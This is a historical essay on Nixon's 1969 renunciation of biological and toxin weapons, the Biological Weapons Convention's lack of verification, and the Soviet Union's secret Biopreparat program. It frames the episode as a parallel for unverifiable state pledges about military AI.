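# Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons, the secret Soviet program, and pledges about military AI

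## The renunciation, the treaty and the secret program

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally give up biological weapons, and by the end of 1972 his government had destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other states signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans the development, production and possession of such weapons. By then the Soviet government was expanding its own secret biological weapons program. It continued the program for about twenty years, for most of that time in breach of the treaty, and denied that the program existed.

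The episode raises the question of whether a state should forgo a weapon or military practice when it cannot tell whether its rival is doing the same. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), as governments promise to keep certain military decisions in human hands.

### Germs, toxins and poison gas

A biological weapon is a living microorganism, with its means of delivery, meant to cause disease in people, animals or crops. The bacteria that cause anthrax and plague are typical choices. A chemical weapon, such as nerve gas, is a poison that harms whoever touches or breathes it but does not multiply in the body or pass from one victim to the next as an infection can. A toxin, such as the one that causes botulism, is a nonliving poison made by a living organism. The official narrative in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development,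 Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* places toxins between biological and chemical agents because they act like chemicals but usually come from biological processes.

Diplomats had long treated biological and chemical weapons together. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war but not their possession, and the United States had still not ratified it in 1969. Gas had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, and many states afterwards kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them. Biological weapons had no comparable record on the modern battlefield and fewer governments depended on them, so the State Department considered them easier to ban.

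### From Nixon's statement to Yeltsin's admission

Nixon's announcement followed the same division. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) promised only that the United States would never use chemical weapons first, which left it free to keep a stockpile and to retaliate. He renounced any use of biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, with no exception for retaliation, and confined research to defence, such as immunization. He had ordered the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. He backed a British draft treaty against germ warfare and hoped that other nations would "follow suit", but he did not make the renunciation conditional on their doing so.

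Nixon's 1969 decision was a unilateral renunciation, in which a state gives up a weapon or practice without requiring others to do the same. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, classes it as a "unilateral initiative", a broader category of steps that may be temporary or lasting and may or may not aim at a response. Nixon's reasons were largely military and political, and did not rest on trust in Moscow.

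The written version of Nixon's announcement, published in the Public Papers of the Presidents as *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), contains an assurance missing from the spoken one. It says the new policy would not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise by an enemy who does not observe these rational restraints", because American intelligence agencies would keep watching other states' biological programs. The policy therefore allowed for the possibility that other states would be dishonest, but it relied on American intelligence to catch them early enough to prevent a surprise.

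Neither version of the announcement mentioned toxins, so it was unclear whether the army could keep making poisons that bacteria produce. On 14 February 1970 the White House extended the renunciation to toxins. The United States began destroying the stocks and converting the facilities in July 1971, with wide press coverage, and continued into 1972.

The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single agreement covering chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons and toxins. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in Washington, London and Moscow on 10 April 1972. The US Senate did not approve it until December 1974, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975.

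The Soviet Union, which had had a biological weapons program since 1928, decided to expand it during the same few years, but nobody outside the Russian archives can date the decision exactly. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a first generation of work that used microorganisms found in nature, and a second that used the new techniques of genetic engineering to make them deadlier or hardier. He places the decision to start the second generation "sometime during 1969‒1971". A top-secret edict of 1971 gave priority to military biotechnology and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that would house much of the work. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the US Congress by Zilinskas's co-author on the main history of the program, dates the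 Central Committee's approval of a "massive expansion" to the very end of 1971.

The uncertainty about when Soviet leaders decided matters for any argument about what caused the program. If they decided late in 1971, they did so two years after Nixon's announcement, when the American stocks were already being destroyed and the treaty text had been agreed. If they decided in 1969, Nixon's announcement may have had no part in it. The evidence does not settle the date. According to Zilinskas, the contemporary documents on the program remain classified, and the officers who ran it have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Outsiders know about the early decisions mostly from Biopreparat scientists, some of them defectors, whose security clearances did not cover high-level policy. Internal papers have surfaced from the program's last years, from 1986 onwards,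 but not from its founding.

There is less doubt about the Soviet program's size. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, spread across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a large open-air test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight of the plants were assigned to stand ready for a major war. Together they could have begun producing agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated program any nation has undertaken.

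Zilinskas writes that the Soviet Union was already violating the treaty's most important provisions when it signed in 1972. Leitenberg dates the violation from 1975, which is legally the safer date because the treaty's prohibitions were not binding until it entered into force. The later date does little to show that the Soviet government acted in good faith, since it was building up its biological weapons program while signing a promise to end it.

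The concealment began to fail in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain. Soviet leaders still denied the program. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reproduces the talking points that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took from the Kremlin to a meeting with his American counterpart in August 1990, which include the sentence "We have no biological weapons." In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia publicly admitted under American pressure that the offensive program had existed and had continued until March of that year. Russian officials have since withdrawn the admission and now maintain that the Soviet work was purely defensive.

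### What the treaty forbids, and who can complain

Under the first article of the BWC, each party promises never to develop, make, obtain or keep germs or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty does not list forbidden germs. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Parties had nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy any banned items they held or turn them to peaceful use. They may not pass such items to others or help anyone else make them.

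The treaty still allows a party to grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, study how an infection spreads in order to protect its troops, and run large plants that make medicines from microorganisms. It does not ban research itself. The British draft had banned research for weapons and provided for on-site checks, but Leitenberg notes that the American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. Whether a culture of bacteria is permitted therefore depends on its purpose and on whether its type and amount are judged to fit that purpose.

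The resulting treaty has no verification, meaning agreed means by which one party checks whether another keeps its commitment. It created no inspectors, and the parties agreed to exchange data on their permitted work only in 1986. Compliance rested largely on each state's word. In the United States, the heads of all federal departments and agencies certified to the president that they were keeping the treaty as of 26 December 1975. That may well have been accurate, but it was the US government reporting on itself. The UN General Assembly had endorsed the text by 110 votes to none in December 1971, before anyone signed it. The French representative abstained, partly because he found the international controls inadequate.

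A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations. If that fails, the treaty offers one route to enforcement, a complaint to the United Nations Security Council that includes all the evidence the party has. The Council may then open an investigation, with which every party has promised to cooperate. As a permanent member of the Council, the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. The accuser would also have had to present its evidence before an investigation could gather more.

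The treaty also lets a state withdraw if it decides its supreme interests are in jeopardy. The state must give three months' notice, with an explanation, to the other parties and the Security Council. The Soviet government never withdrew. Doing so would have revealed to everyone what it was doing, and staying in carried little risk as long as nobody could prove a violation.

### Why neither honesty nor cheating was visible

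Stopping an activity leaves little visible evidence, but the American government destroyed bombs in front of reporters, published more about its chemical and biological research, and in August 1972 let a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. Bidgood and Revill use the term "demonstrative verification" for steps a state takes by itself to show others that it has done what it promised. Such steps prove only what happened to the stocks and buildings on show, not that there are no others elsewhere. Petrovsky complained afterwards that his visit had been superficial. Zilinskas reports that the conversion had hardly begun, so Petrovsky had seen the place much as the army left it.

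Other American safeguards were not meant for foreign governments to see. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the secret order in which Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, passed the new policy to the government, required an annual review of all US biological research, with recommendations to the president. A yearly review constrains officials who might be tempted to gradually return to weapons work, but it could not reassure Moscow because the order was classified.

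A program that continues in secret is hard to detect because much of biology is dual use, meaning that the same equipment or knowledge can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. The tanks that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. A laboratory that studies why a germ resists antibiotics may be looking for a treatment or for a germ that no treatment can stop. The Soviet program exploited this overlap. In 1974, three years after the secret edict that founded Biopreparat, the government issued another edict to speed up biotechnology in medicine, agriculture and industry. A foreign analyst who noticed new institutes and new money for microbiology could therefore attribute them to civilian work, which was partly true. The plants held in reserve for wartime were even harder to identify, since inspectors might find no weapons in a factory that was still waiting for an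 order to produce them.

Nuclear arms control was easier to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, and states without agreed inspections can monitor each other with their own instruments, which Bidgood and Revill call national technical means. But a germ-weapons institute and a vaccine institute both look like laboratory buildings from above.

An honest state and a cheating one could look much the same from outside, so a rival had to judge by what it already believed. In this case, each side misjudged the other. The United States had given up its weapons, but the secret police told scientists in the Soviet program at briefings that American weapons work continued. The Soviet Union had given up nothing, and for years its treaty partners could not prove it.

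A promise to keep human judgment in military command has the same weakness if outsiders cannot tell whether an officer or a machine is deciding. The lesson of the Soviet case for such promises depends on why Moscow cheated and what consequences the cheating had. There are four views to test. The first is that the United States was right to give up germ weapons whatever Moscow did, because it had little use for them and its own reasons to get rid of them. The second is that a rival will exploit any restraint that nobody can check, and that the BWC gave the Soviet Union cover to build the weapons the United States had given up. The third is that Soviet leaders assumed Washington had merely hidden its program and decided to hide one of their own. The fourth is that the causes lay inside the Soviet system, where scientists who needed money for modern biology and generals who wanted a new weapon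 would have pushed for the program whatever the Americans did.

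## The view that giving up germ weapons was right whatever Moscow did

When Nixon's officials advised him to give up germ weapons, they knew almost nothing about the Soviet ones. According to the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), the minutes of a discussion on 30 October, Edward Proctor of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told his colleagues that the agency had information on chemical warfare exercises in Warsaw Pact countries but none on biological ones. The officials at the meeting therefore didn't know enough about what Moscow was doing to base the decision on it.

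According to the first of the four views, this ignorance did no harm. Most of the officials concluded that germ weapons could do very little for the United States, whether or not the Soviet Union had them too. On that reasoning, even a huge Soviet program, though dangerous, would have been no reason for the United States to keep its own germ weapons.

### How the 1969 review reached its answer

On 30 April 1969, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review of the U.S. chemical and biological programs. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, reports that Laird expected growing criticism of the programs and wanted an immediate study by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Nixon ordered the study on 28 May in the council's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), or NSSM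 59, which covered both the threat to the United States and its allies and the circumstances in which chemical and biological agents might be useful. Usefulness influenced the result much more than the threat did.

The Defense Department was slow to contribute. According to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Laird wanted the views of the Pentagon's various offices included, and two officials wrote to Kissinger about the resulting delay. Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. The Pentagon then brought two contradictory positions to the review. Laird's office recommended keeping only defensive research, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the armed services, wanted to keep everything, including lethal weapons.

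A panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee finished its own study that summer, and on 22 October Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, sent its recommendations to Kissinger. Wampler summarizes them as renouncing all offensive biological warfare, buying nothing more for it, destroying the existing stocks and building no new ones. DuBridge asked for wide publicity if Nixon agreed, because he thought years of unclear policy had left the public deeply sceptical.

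The first military argument was that germ weapons might be too slow for their main official purpose, which was to retaliate if an enemy used them first. A germ attack becomes apparent only when people fall ill. The victim must then identify the disease, work out who spread it, deliver its own germs and wait for them to incubate. DuBridge later estimated that incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two, according to minutes reprinted in Mauroni's *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (2014). By the time the retaliation took effect, the war might be over or might have turned nuclear.

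Germ weapons were also unreliable. The National Security Council staff noted that a small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could confidently predict or confine the effects. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to Eastern Europe. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, replied that the population could be prepared, but did not say whether the epidemic might spread.

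The United States also already had nuclear weapons. Ronald Spiers of the State Department could imagine a war in which the country used germs first, almost as a strategic weapon, but he thought it would be using nuclear weapons by then as well. Kissinger asked why the country would need germs in that case. Vannoy said the need would depend on how much destruction the country wanted.

National Security Council staff also considered a secret attack on the American population, which they thought possible. They concluded that because the country was unlikely to detect either the attack or the attacker, there was "really nothing the U.S. can do" beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices. The first view is strongest here, because a stock of American anthrax is no use against an unknown attacker, and the United States had a more dependable threat against attackers it could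 identify.

Vannoy's one good reply was that if the two powers ever agreed on strict limits to nuclear weapons, the United States might face a strong Soviet germ capability with nothing to match it. This is the only case in the October minutes in which Soviet behaviour might have reversed the answer. It shows that the whole argument assumed a large nuclear arsenal, which made germ weapons redundant, so the same reasoning would not apply to a state without one. The assumption held for the United States because later agreements left both powers with thousands of nuclear warheads.

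### The meeting of 18 November

Kissinger wrote to Nixon on 17 November that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported research for defensive purposes only, and he recommended this too. The National Security Council met the next afternoon. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, had prepared a briefing in which he began by admitting that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was limited. Nixon remarked, "I hope we know more about ours than about theirs."

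General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the weapons, mainly as a deterrent. Without them, he said, the United States could answer a germ attack only with a massive conventional response or a nuclear one, which might escalate. The program cost only $7 million a year for agents and delivery systems. The plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but if it closed, reopening it would take two to three years. Wheeler also said that it was hard to verify what an enemy had. Since nobody could be sure that the Soviet Union lacked germ weapons, he wanted to keep the existing stockpile and the option to make more.

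DuBridge then questioned the value of retaliating with germs, and a few exchanges later Wheeler gave way. He said the chiefs "don't feel as strongly about BW [biological warfare] as about CW [chemical warfare]" and would like a minimal research program aimed at defence.

The minutes record no other reason for the retreat, but the comparison with chemical weapons probably explains most of it. Wheeler had spent much of his opening statement on gas. He thought armies avoided using it against enemies who also had it, and he believed the Soviet stock was larger than the American one. Laird, who spoke after him, warned that people who opposed biological warfare also turned against chemical warfare, and that the country needed chemical weapons as a deterrent. Since the summer he had been urging his staff to stop using the joint term "CBW". If the chiefs had to give something up, germ weapons were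 the smaller loss. No document records an explicit bargain, and Wheeler conceded before Laird made his argument. But *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), a thesis for the US Army's staff college, cites press reports that Laird acknowledged having to overcome the chiefs' opposition. They did not contest Nixon's decision in public after he made it.

Nobody in the minutes predicted that the Soviet Union would follow the American example or proposed waiting to see whether it would. Philip Farley of the arms control agency raised the difficulty of inspection, but as a problem for the British draft treaty. Officials had already found a way to avoid that problem in October. William Cargo of the State Department observed that verification would matter less if the United States limited itself to research anyway. His colleague Richard Pedersen agreed that after a unilateral limitation the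 government could argue for the treaty "for what we would get out of it". A treaty without inspections is dangerous for a state that gives up something valuable in return for the other side's promise. But on this reasoning the United States would give up nothing more by signing, so any Soviet compliance would be a gain.

### Reasons beyond the battlefield

The weak military value of germ weapons explains why the government could do without them, but it does not fully explain the public renunciation, since an army can simply let an unwanted program run down. Kissinger made this point in October, when he called the program's low priority a form of tacit arms control and warned that attention from senior officials sometimes raises a program's priority.

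One reason to renounce germ weapons was the danger of teaching other countries to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview given at the age of 94, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who informally advised Kissinger, recalled touring Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, in 1963. He was then a summer consultant to the arms control agency. A colonel showed him a building of about seven storeys with false windows and said it held a 10,000-gallon reactor for growing anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to get rid of it, because the United States could afford expensive weapons that most countries could not, and developing a cheap one would undermine that advantage.

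This argument also does not depend on Soviet restraint. It concerns countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union already had. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a state could acquire germ weapons before nuclear ones. It is harder to tell how much the argument influenced Nixon. Meselson calls it unbeatable, and he got it to Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard and who had asked for his advice when they met by chance at Boston airport. Yet when Kissinger listed for Nixon the arguments for keeping only defensive research, he left this one out and wrote about nuclear deterrence, uncertain effects, the risk of escalation and international law. Ramsden, who worked without the classified papers, does count preventing proliferation among the government's aims, but concludes that the problems of using the weapons decided the matter.

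The papers show the wish to protect the chemical arsenal more plainly. The same decisions that ended the germ weapons program kept a chemical stockpile of about 30,000 tons of agent, apart from mustard gas that Laird wanted to destroy. Nixon's directive abolished the term "CBW", and in December Laird wrote to other senior officials that the term misled the public by suggesting the chemical and biological programs were related. Mauroni, who favours chemical deterrence, thinks the separation failed politically because Congress kept treating the two together, and that chemical modernization suffered as a result.

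Public opinion had prompted the review. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and critics at home and abroad called this chemical warfare. In March 1968 more than 6,000 sheep died near the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Ramsden ranks this as the most notable of several incidents that turned Congress against the programs. On the eve of the November meeting, Laird told Kissinger that people could support biological research but nobody could support biological warfare. Nixon also wanted credit. Wampler quotes the diary of Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, which says Kissinger presented the decision to the White House staff as something Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved.

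There is less evidence for a link with the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the nuclear negotiations then just beginning with the Soviet Union. Helping the talks was at most a hoped-for benefit. Ramsden reports that Senator Mike Mansfield and Representative Gerald Ford expected the announcement to help the talks. But the minutes of 18 November mention them only as a precedent for briefing Congress, and Kissinger's memorandum records a worry that supporting the British draft might weaken American opposition to unverifiable terms in other agreements.

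These political reasons depend more on Moscow's conduct than the military one does. Soviet cheating could spoil an example meant for other countries and embarrass a president who had presented the decision as a step towards peace. It would not revive news coverage of the sheep or change how long anthrax takes to incubate. The renunciation could therefore lose some of its value if the Soviet Union ignored it, but still be militarily sound.

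### The public promise and the secret order

In the secret directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), Kissinger repeated the publicly announced restriction to defensive research. He added that the policy did not rule out research into the "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to determine what defences the country needed.

The qualification came out of a dispute in October. Vannoy had argued that the army needed offensive weapons to test its defences and that purely defensive research was pointless. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, replied that some of the existing work, such as the development of spray equipment, served only offensive purposes. He proposed to draw the line at engineering, so that scientists could study a germ and how it might reach its victims but could not develop it into a weapon ready for quick production.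 Proctor also wanted to exclude preparations for mass production. Warren Nutter, an assistant secretary of defense, agreed that there was a difference but said it was hard to draw a line.

A vaccine developer needs to know which germs an enemy could use and how they would behave as an aerosol, so the secret clause was not a plan to cheat. Still, the public heard only about immunization and safety, while officials knew that the permitted research included work that looked offensive. Kissinger had asked in October whether the British draft treaty would allow offensive research for defensive purposes, and Spiers had said no.

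Officials still had trouble separating defensive from offensive research. In July 1970 Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff pointed out that the government was unclear about the need for classified biological research, citing statements by Kissinger as examples. The first annual review under the directive, completed in February 1971, recommended that a committee define the research program more precisely and decide which parts should be secret.

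### Why the toxins went too

Toxins raised the same problem in a form the government could solve. According to a December 1969 memorandum by Guhin, which Wampler cites, the armed forces held about 23,000 cartridges filled with botulinum toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating toxin that causes symptoms like food poisoning, and research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. A January paper put the bulk stocks lower, at less than 15 pounds of lethal toxin and 100 pounds of the incapacitating kind. The press soon noticed that the departments disagreed about whether Nixon's announcement covered toxins.

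On 31 December Kissinger ordered a study. Officials met to discuss it on 29 January 1970 and spent much of the meeting on what counted as a toxin. McRae classed toxins as chemicals because most do not reproduce, but the United States could make them in quantity only by growing living organisms.

The officials considered three policies. The government could keep the right to develop, make and stockpile all toxins. It could give up toxins that came from bacteria but keep the right to make others by chemical synthesis. Or it could limit itself to defensive research on toxins. According to Meselson, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep every toxin, Laird wanted to keep those that chemists could make, and the State Department wanted none. Kissinger favoured the second policy. He worried that a complete ban would force the government to check that no weapon in its chemical arsenal also occurred in nature.

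Kissinger asked whether the other side could tell a defensive research program from a full one. Vannoy said it could not without fairly full inspection. McRae agreed that the distinction would be hard to see, although the other side might be able to see that there was no delivery equipment, such as spray tanks. Kissinger wondered what announcing a defensive program would accomplish. McRae asked whether the army would not be "getting into biological production by the back door" if it made toxins from bacteria. Frank Shakespeare, the head of the government's overseas information agency, thought making toxins that way would undo the effect of Nixon's November statement.

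The middle course, a rule based on how a toxin was made, would not have solved the problem. Shakespeare asked what would stop a government from growing toxins in bacteria and saying that it had synthesized them. Kissinger suggested closing the bacterial plants, but McRae pointed out that factories producing toxins could produce biological weapons. Testing a sample would not have shown how the toxin was made. McRae described a synthetic toxin from a laboratory in West Berlin that nobody could distinguish from the natural product.

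A wider ban is easier to believe because it leaves fewer lawful activities that look like violations and could give a violator an excuse. Suppose a foreign analyst had learned in 1972 that the US Army was running large fermentation tanks. If the government had kept bacterial toxins, the tanks would have had an innocent explanation, so the analyst would have learned nothing. If it had kept only synthetic toxins, the tanks would have looked suspicious, but a stockpile of toxin would still have been legitimate. Once the government had given up all toxins, the army had no permitted use for either beyond what defensive research required.

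Nixon made the decision at his retreat in Key Biscayne, Florida, in February. Meselson had written a paper for Kissinger, *What Policy for Toxins?*, that discussed technical matters such as the weight of artillery shells. It also had a section on the president's authority and credibility, in which Meselson borrowed a newspaper editorial's question about how a president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. The question was unfair, since Nixon had renounced only the first use of nerve gas, but it expressed the political danger concisely. Meselson says Kissinger told him afterwards that this section was the only thing that mattered to Nixon. Meselson was recalling Kissinger's account many years later, and the story flatters him, but it fits the January minutes, in which officials repeatedly asked what the public and other governments would believe.

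In the part of the announcement Ramsden quotes, the White House explained that large-scale toxin production would need facilities similar to those for biological agents, so it would be hard to know what such a plant was making. On 20 February a secret directive, NSDM 44, recorded that the United States would not produce toxins for military operations, stockpile them or retaliate with them, whether they came from organisms or were synthesised. Research for defence could continue.

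The government did not apply the same reasoning to research. It could have made its promise easier to believe by publishing all its biological work, or by banning experiments on offensive techniques even when they had a defensive purpose, but either step might have weakened defences. It chose the more credible rule for toxins, where it had much less to lose. McRae thought botulinum a poor military weapon because troops could be immunized against it and masks gave good protection, and Vannoy could say only that better toxins might be on the horizon.

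### What the renunciation could prove

The main weakness of the first view is in explaining what other governments could learn from the renunciation, because the United States gave up little. Wheeler measured the American stockpile in pounds rather than tons, although the staff paper also mentioned replacing 16 tons a year of wheat rust, a crop disease, at a cost of $800,000. The larger sacrifice was the production plant, which would take years to replace. Even so, the United States gave up a weapon that its own officials found little use for and kept the chemical weapons that its generals valued.

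A government committed to disarmament would have given up germ weapons in 1969, but so would one that was unwilling to make sacrifices and only wanted to get rid of useless weapons to protect its useful ones. The decision therefore strongly suggested that Washington saw little value in germ weapons, but it gave observers little reason to think Washington would give up a weapon it wanted for the sake of an agreement.

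The usual reply is that a promise resting on self-interest is the least likely to be broken. A state that has given up a valuable weapon is tempted to return to it whenever relations worsen, but it has nothing to gain by returning to a useless one. On this argument, other governments could believe Nixon's promise without trusting his goodwill, provided they followed the reasoning about incubation, weather and nuclear weapons and saw that it applied to the United States. The reply has some merit, but it depends on other governments sharing the American judgment of the weapon. A government that thought germ weapons worth having, as the Soviet government evidently did, would find it harder to believe that a rival had given them up.

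Renunciation also has to serve the interests of every part of the government. In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church found that the CIA had kept a small store of toxins and biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in apparent violation of Nixon's orders. The review had covered whether germs were useful in a war between major powers, but the CIA had worked with Fort Detrick on poisons for assassination, where a few grams are enough and a two-week delay may not matter. The store did not amount to a military program, but it shows that a weapon with no value to the army may have some value to another agency.

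Interests can also change. The officials of 1969 judged the germs they knew. Within a few years genetic engineering raised the possibility of agents that were more useful militarily, and a promise based only on the old defects would have weakened as those defects became easier to fix. Some officials had valued the choice partly because it was reversible. In the National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written for the October meeting, the staff noted that the country could quickly make agents for offensive use if it had a research base and kept the existing plant in readiness. The government later gave up that safeguard, and in 1971 it transferred the Pine Bluff plant to the health department for a toxicology centre. Closing the plant and signing a treaty made a reversal slower and more embarrassing, so the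 promise no longer depended on the military judgment alone.

The argument that Soviet cheating was irrelevant survives these objections if it concerns only whether the United States should have kept germ weapons. American anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet anthrax. Vaccines, detectors and intelligence might have, and how much of them the country needed depended heavily on what the Soviet Union was doing. The agencies had agreed on this in November 1969. They wanted more emphasis on defence and better intelligence about other countries' programs, and their options paper listed a greater risk of technological surprise as a drawback of purely defensive research. But by July 1970 Laird was planning to cut biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million. The annual review of February 1971 found American intelligence on the Soviet and Chinese programs inadequate,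 more than a year after Nixon had assured the public that such intelligence would guard the country against surprise.

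## The view that restraint nobody can check will be exploited

By early 1971 the United States had renounced biological weapons but still knew very little about the Soviet ones. Critics of unverified arms control consider that a mistake, however useful or useless the weapons were. They argue that an agreement without checks restrains only governments that keep their word, which gives an advantage to any government willing to continue in secret if it expects not to be caught.

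General Wheeler used a limited form of this argument in November 1969, when he told Nixon that the difficulty of verifying an enemy's stockpile was a reason to keep the American one. He gave way on germ weapons at the same meeting. Critics of arms control made a much broader case in the 1980s. In *Disinformation*, an article in the American magazine *Commentary*, Epstein (1982) argued that the CIA could not verify any arms agreement with Moscow because the Soviet government could tamper with the evidence. His main example was nuclear missiles. He thought Soviet engineers had doctored the signals the missiles sent back during tests, so that American analysts underestimated their accuracy. He acknowledged that American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether this had happened.

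Epstein also claimed that Soviet agents had misled Nixon in 1969. Two Soviet officials in New York, code-named Fedora and Tophat, had offered to spy for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). According to Epstein, they reported that Soviet leaders were alarmed by an American lead in chemical and biological weapons and were about to start a crash program to catch up. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told Nixon. A freeze on both sides looked like a way to keep the American lead. Soon after Nixon's announcement, the two agents reported that Moscow had abandoned its program. Epstein believed that both men had been working for the KGB, the Soviet secret police, all along.

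There are good reasons to doubt this story. The officials who reviewed American policy in 1969 based their arguments on the weaknesses of germ weapons, and the CIA's representative told them he had no information on Soviet biological exercises. To prove the reports false, Epstein cited Soviet equipment that Israel captured in 1973, but that equipment was for chemical warfare, and Nixon had kept the American chemical stockpile. Tophat was Dmitri Polyakov, a military intelligence officer whom the Soviet government executed in 1988 for spying for the United States.

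The Reagan administration applied the general argument to nuclear testing. In July 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that his country would stop nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Bidgood and Revill report that the administration distrusted such pauses because nobody could verify them and either side could easily end them. Some people in Washington also suspected that the Soviet Union had first finished its current round of tests and so would give up nothing by stopping. A Soviet official could have suspected much the same of Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

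Applied to the BWC, the critics' argument has four steps:

- The United States could not see whether the Soviet Union was keeping a promise to give up germ weapons.
- Soviet leaders were willing to break such a promise if they expected to get away with it.
- By disarming first, the United States gave up something that protected it, or that it could have traded for inspections.
- The Soviet Union therefore gained an advantage that it would not otherwise have had.

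The Soviet record leaves little doubt that Soviet leaders were willing to cheat and that American intelligence could see very little of what they were doing. People disagree about whether disarming first harmed the United States at all, and whether an unverified treaty contributed to the Soviet program.

### How the treaty came to have no inspections

In July 1968 British diplomats at the disarmament conference in Geneva suggested dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones because an agreement might be easier to reach. On 10 July 1969 the British minister Fred Mulley presented a full draft treaty, along with a draft Security Council resolution. He told Parliament that the treaty would ban the use, production and possession of biological weapons (Hansard, *Chemical and Biological Warfare*).

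In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council noted that the United States could support the British draft only if it limited itself to defensive research. Even then, they wrote, the decision would depend on questions such as verification and how other countries responded. Nixon endorsed the draft's principles the next month, before anyone had settled how verification would work.

For the next year and a half, the Soviet government insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. In August 1970 American diplomats in Geneva reported signs that this might change, and on 30 March 1971 the Soviet delegation presented its own draft covering only biological weapons and toxins. Guhin, in *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, told Kissinger the same day that it looked very similar to the British draft. He thought Moscow was assuming that the United States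 would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol, since the Soviet ambassador had earlier linked the two. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report that August in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called the change a sudden end to two years of Soviet criticism of the British draft.

In *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, Kissinger told Nixon that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. Both relied on United Nations bodies to investigate complaints. This seems to contradict Leitenberg, who says that the British draft contained on-site checks and that the two superpowers removed them. Both are probably right, but about different kinds of inspection. Investigators might have visited a suspected site after a complaint, but no one would have routinely inspected states that had not been accused.

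Kissinger also explained why every American agency accepted a system that relied on complaints. Inspections would work only if they were extremely intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and the weapons were of doubtful use anyway. The agencies therefore considered complaints "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". But a system can be the only one attainable and still fail to catch a violator. The agencies could call complaints adequate only because they did not think a violation would matter much.

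Kissinger added that it was in the American interest to bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted on its own. This is the best evidence for the claim that disarming first weakened Washington's reason to insist on checks. Like the officials at the October 1969 meeting, Kissinger could treat any Soviet promise as a gain. The government's other priorities also support this claim. Secretary of State William Rogers planned to "reject firmly" Soviet clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol banned tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, but neither he nor Kissinger mentioned any comparable demand about verification.

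But the timing is evidence against blaming the lack of inspections mainly on the renunciation. The British government wrote a draft treaty without routine inspections four months before Nixon's announcement. American agencies also did not want Soviet inspectors in their laboratories, and they would have objected at least as strongly if those laboratories had still been making weapons. Nixon's decision probably removed a reason to fight for inspections, but no government involved had proposed the kind that might have found the Soviet program.

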